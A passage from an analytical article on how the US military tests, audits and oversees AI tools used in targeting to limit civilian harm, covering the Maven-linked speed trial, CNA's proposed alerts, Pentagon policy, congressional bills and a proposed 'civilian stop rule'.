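The same document describes a test that measured only speed. The centre built a prototype AI assistant on AskSage, an Army AI platform, to help staff analyse information about civilians. In an exercise by the XVIII Airborne Corps, staff using a version connected to Maven reportedly cut the time they needed to validate such information by 97%. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the figure and that saving time doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. The department gives no error rate. A better trial would have included some false records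 and counted how many of them staff caught with and without the assistant.

### Auditing real strikes

Exercises can't show whether casualty estimates are right. Checking the estimates requires comparing them with what happened, as researchers have said for years. The Pentagon was building a data platform for information on civilian harm, due for first use on 1 October 2025, but Defense Department components ended the funding, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026).

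An auditor should also recheck targets that never caused a scandal. In the earlier invented example, about 0.4% of the program's clearances were wrong. A random sample of 100 cleared targets would contain none of these errors about two-thirds of the time, and a command could present that as a clean audit. The auditor would do better to check mainly old records in towns, plus a smaller random sample in case there are errors elsewhere.

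To repeat a check, an auditor needs the version of the no-strike list it used, the images, the reports an agent opened, the model version and a record of any override. The National Archives has already said that US agencies should keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them for decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

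### CNA's proposed alerts

In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski suggested four functions that AI could perform before a strike. All four compare the plan with something visible on camera, so they could catch errors that a second search of the no-strike list would repeat.

| Function | What it could catch at the warehouse | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alert staff to people arriving near the target | Families joining the Tuesday queue | Patients already inside the clinic |
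| Compare the estimate's images with newer ones | Cars outside a house that used to look empty | A family that has no car |
| Detect that a tracked vehicle is no longer the same one | A civilian truck mistaken for the one carrying rockets | A correctly tracked truck with a child in the cab |
| Recognise protective symbols | A red crescent on the clinic's roof | A clinic or school without a symbol |

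The evidence for the proposed alerts is thin, and Lewis and Ilachinski call their work "merely a first step". They say that Australian forces have conducted field experiments showing that recognising symbols is useful. They also examined a US drone strike in Kabul and found that several of their proposals might have helped avert the civilian harm. Studying a past strike is a reasonable way to generate ideas, but anyone who knows how the strike went wrong can think of an alert that would have caught the mistake. A harder test would be to run the alerts on hundreds of ordinary missions and count the false alarms.

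They also warn that a symbol doesn't prove that a site is protected, because fighters may misuse it. An alert should therefore prompt someone to check the site again, and a newly arrived crowd should trigger a new estimate. Adding a yellow icon to a screen already full of them would meet the requirement for an alert but wouldn't help anyone.

### The rules in force

*DoDI 3000.17* (2023) is the Pentagon's main policy on preventing and responding to civilian harm. It sets out responsibilities and procedures, and helps carry out the 2022 action plan. Its stated purpose doesn't mention AI, but a command auditing an automated check would need the people and data the policy provides for.

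The instruction still appears to be in force, since the Department of War's *DTM-26-001*, a memorandum from its public affairs chief dated 9 June 2026, lists it as a reference. In February 2025 two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, Hegseth had announced no decision as of April 2026, but the steering committee had stopped meeting and many of the dedicated staff had gone. The inspectors concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction, a policy that federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy rejected their call for a plan to ensure compliance.

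The Federalist Society commentary *Refocus Civilian Harm Mitigation on Fighting Enemy War Crimes* objects that the instruction and action plan burden US forces with guidance that goes beyond legal restrictions. That objection is about how cautious commanders should be, and it isn't a good argument against testing, since even a commander who wants the fewest possible restrictions needs to know whether a building is a barracks. Officials at the Joint Staff and combatant commands told the inspectors that the cuts increased the risk to missions and to US personnel. Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and he may partly restore it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

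The Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI is even weaker because it is a memo rather than an instruction. In October 2026 the GAO published a review of ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this. But the division that helps teach staff about the guidance had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

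### What Congress could require

According to Lyngaas, Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions". At the September hearing, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, responded to such assurances by saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares several bills on military AI. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require tests in realistic conditions, training in how to question or override an AI system, and a repository of failures. The House version would set up a programme for reporting incidents and extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to AI that materially influences decisions about using force. That would be a "big change", according to Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's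 *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

These were still proposals when Just Security compared them in July, and negotiators usually settle a final text around the end of the year. Most of the monitoring provisions concern technical failures, and few specifically cover civilian harm or people relying too much on a system, which is a serious gap. For example, if Palantir is right that its software wasn't to blame for Minab, a repository of software failures might have no entry for the school.

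Members of Congress can also ask questions without passing a law. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI had identified the Minab school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. The second question is too easy to answer, because staff had reviewed the building several times and the Pentagon could perhaps truthfully say yes. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The most revealing answers would be dates and numbers, such as the age of the image a reviewer saw or how many targets the same reviewer rejected that day.

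### A mandatory pause

Hudson proposes that Congress create a "civilian stop rule". Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger an independent review, a public explanation and a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions. He borrows the idea from software companies' "error budgets", under which a service that fails too often gets no new releases until engineers understand and fix the problem. The Red Cross similarly recommends that forces retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or lawfulness.

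The rule would need careful drafting, because someone has to define "grave" and "comparable", and an enemy could try to trigger a pause with invented casualties. Suspending a whole platform could also switch off the program that finds listed hospitals along with the one that recommends targets. After Minab, it would have made more sense to pause only strikes on fixed targets with old records until someone had looked at a new image, and to keep the list check running. But a command that chooses what to suspend may choose something it hardly uses, so someone outside the command should take part in the decision.

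Commands can pause operations when they want to. In late June 2026, US Southern Command halted its strikes on suspected drug boats, partly to evaluate its procedures and partly to help Venezuela after an earthquake. It resumed in August with revised guidance on identifying vessels, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*. The pause was much easier than one in the middle of a war would be, because no army was advancing on US forces. The command kept its findings internal, citing operational security, so outsiders can't tell whether the new guidance fixed anything.

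Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew which buildings a program overlooks could hide weapons in them. But a miss rate from an exercise, or the percentage of warnings that officers override, reveals much less. Inspectors with security clearances could examine the details and publish the overall figures, much as the Pentagon's inspector general released a redacted report on the civilian harm programme.

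### Testing for a larger war

The objections about delay are stronger in the kind of war Deptula expects with China. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* accepts that the present style of human oversight can't work at machine speed, and concludes that allies should redesign it and agree now on which judgements humans will keep making. Much of the testing can also happen before a war, when it delays no strikes.

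A large war would also bring new failures. A defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Chinese jamming could cause weapons aimed at military targets to hit civilians. The US collateral damage estimate assumes guidance works as designed, so an exercise for such a war should include jammed weapons as well as a broken connection to the no-strike list.

Investigating every strike afterwards may be impossible. According to the Department of War, a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, found that large-scale combat may require assessing overall harm instead of individual incidents. An overall death toll for a city wouldn't show which estimates had been wrong. Investigators could still choose a few hundred strikes at random and study those closely, provided the command had kept the estimate for each strike.
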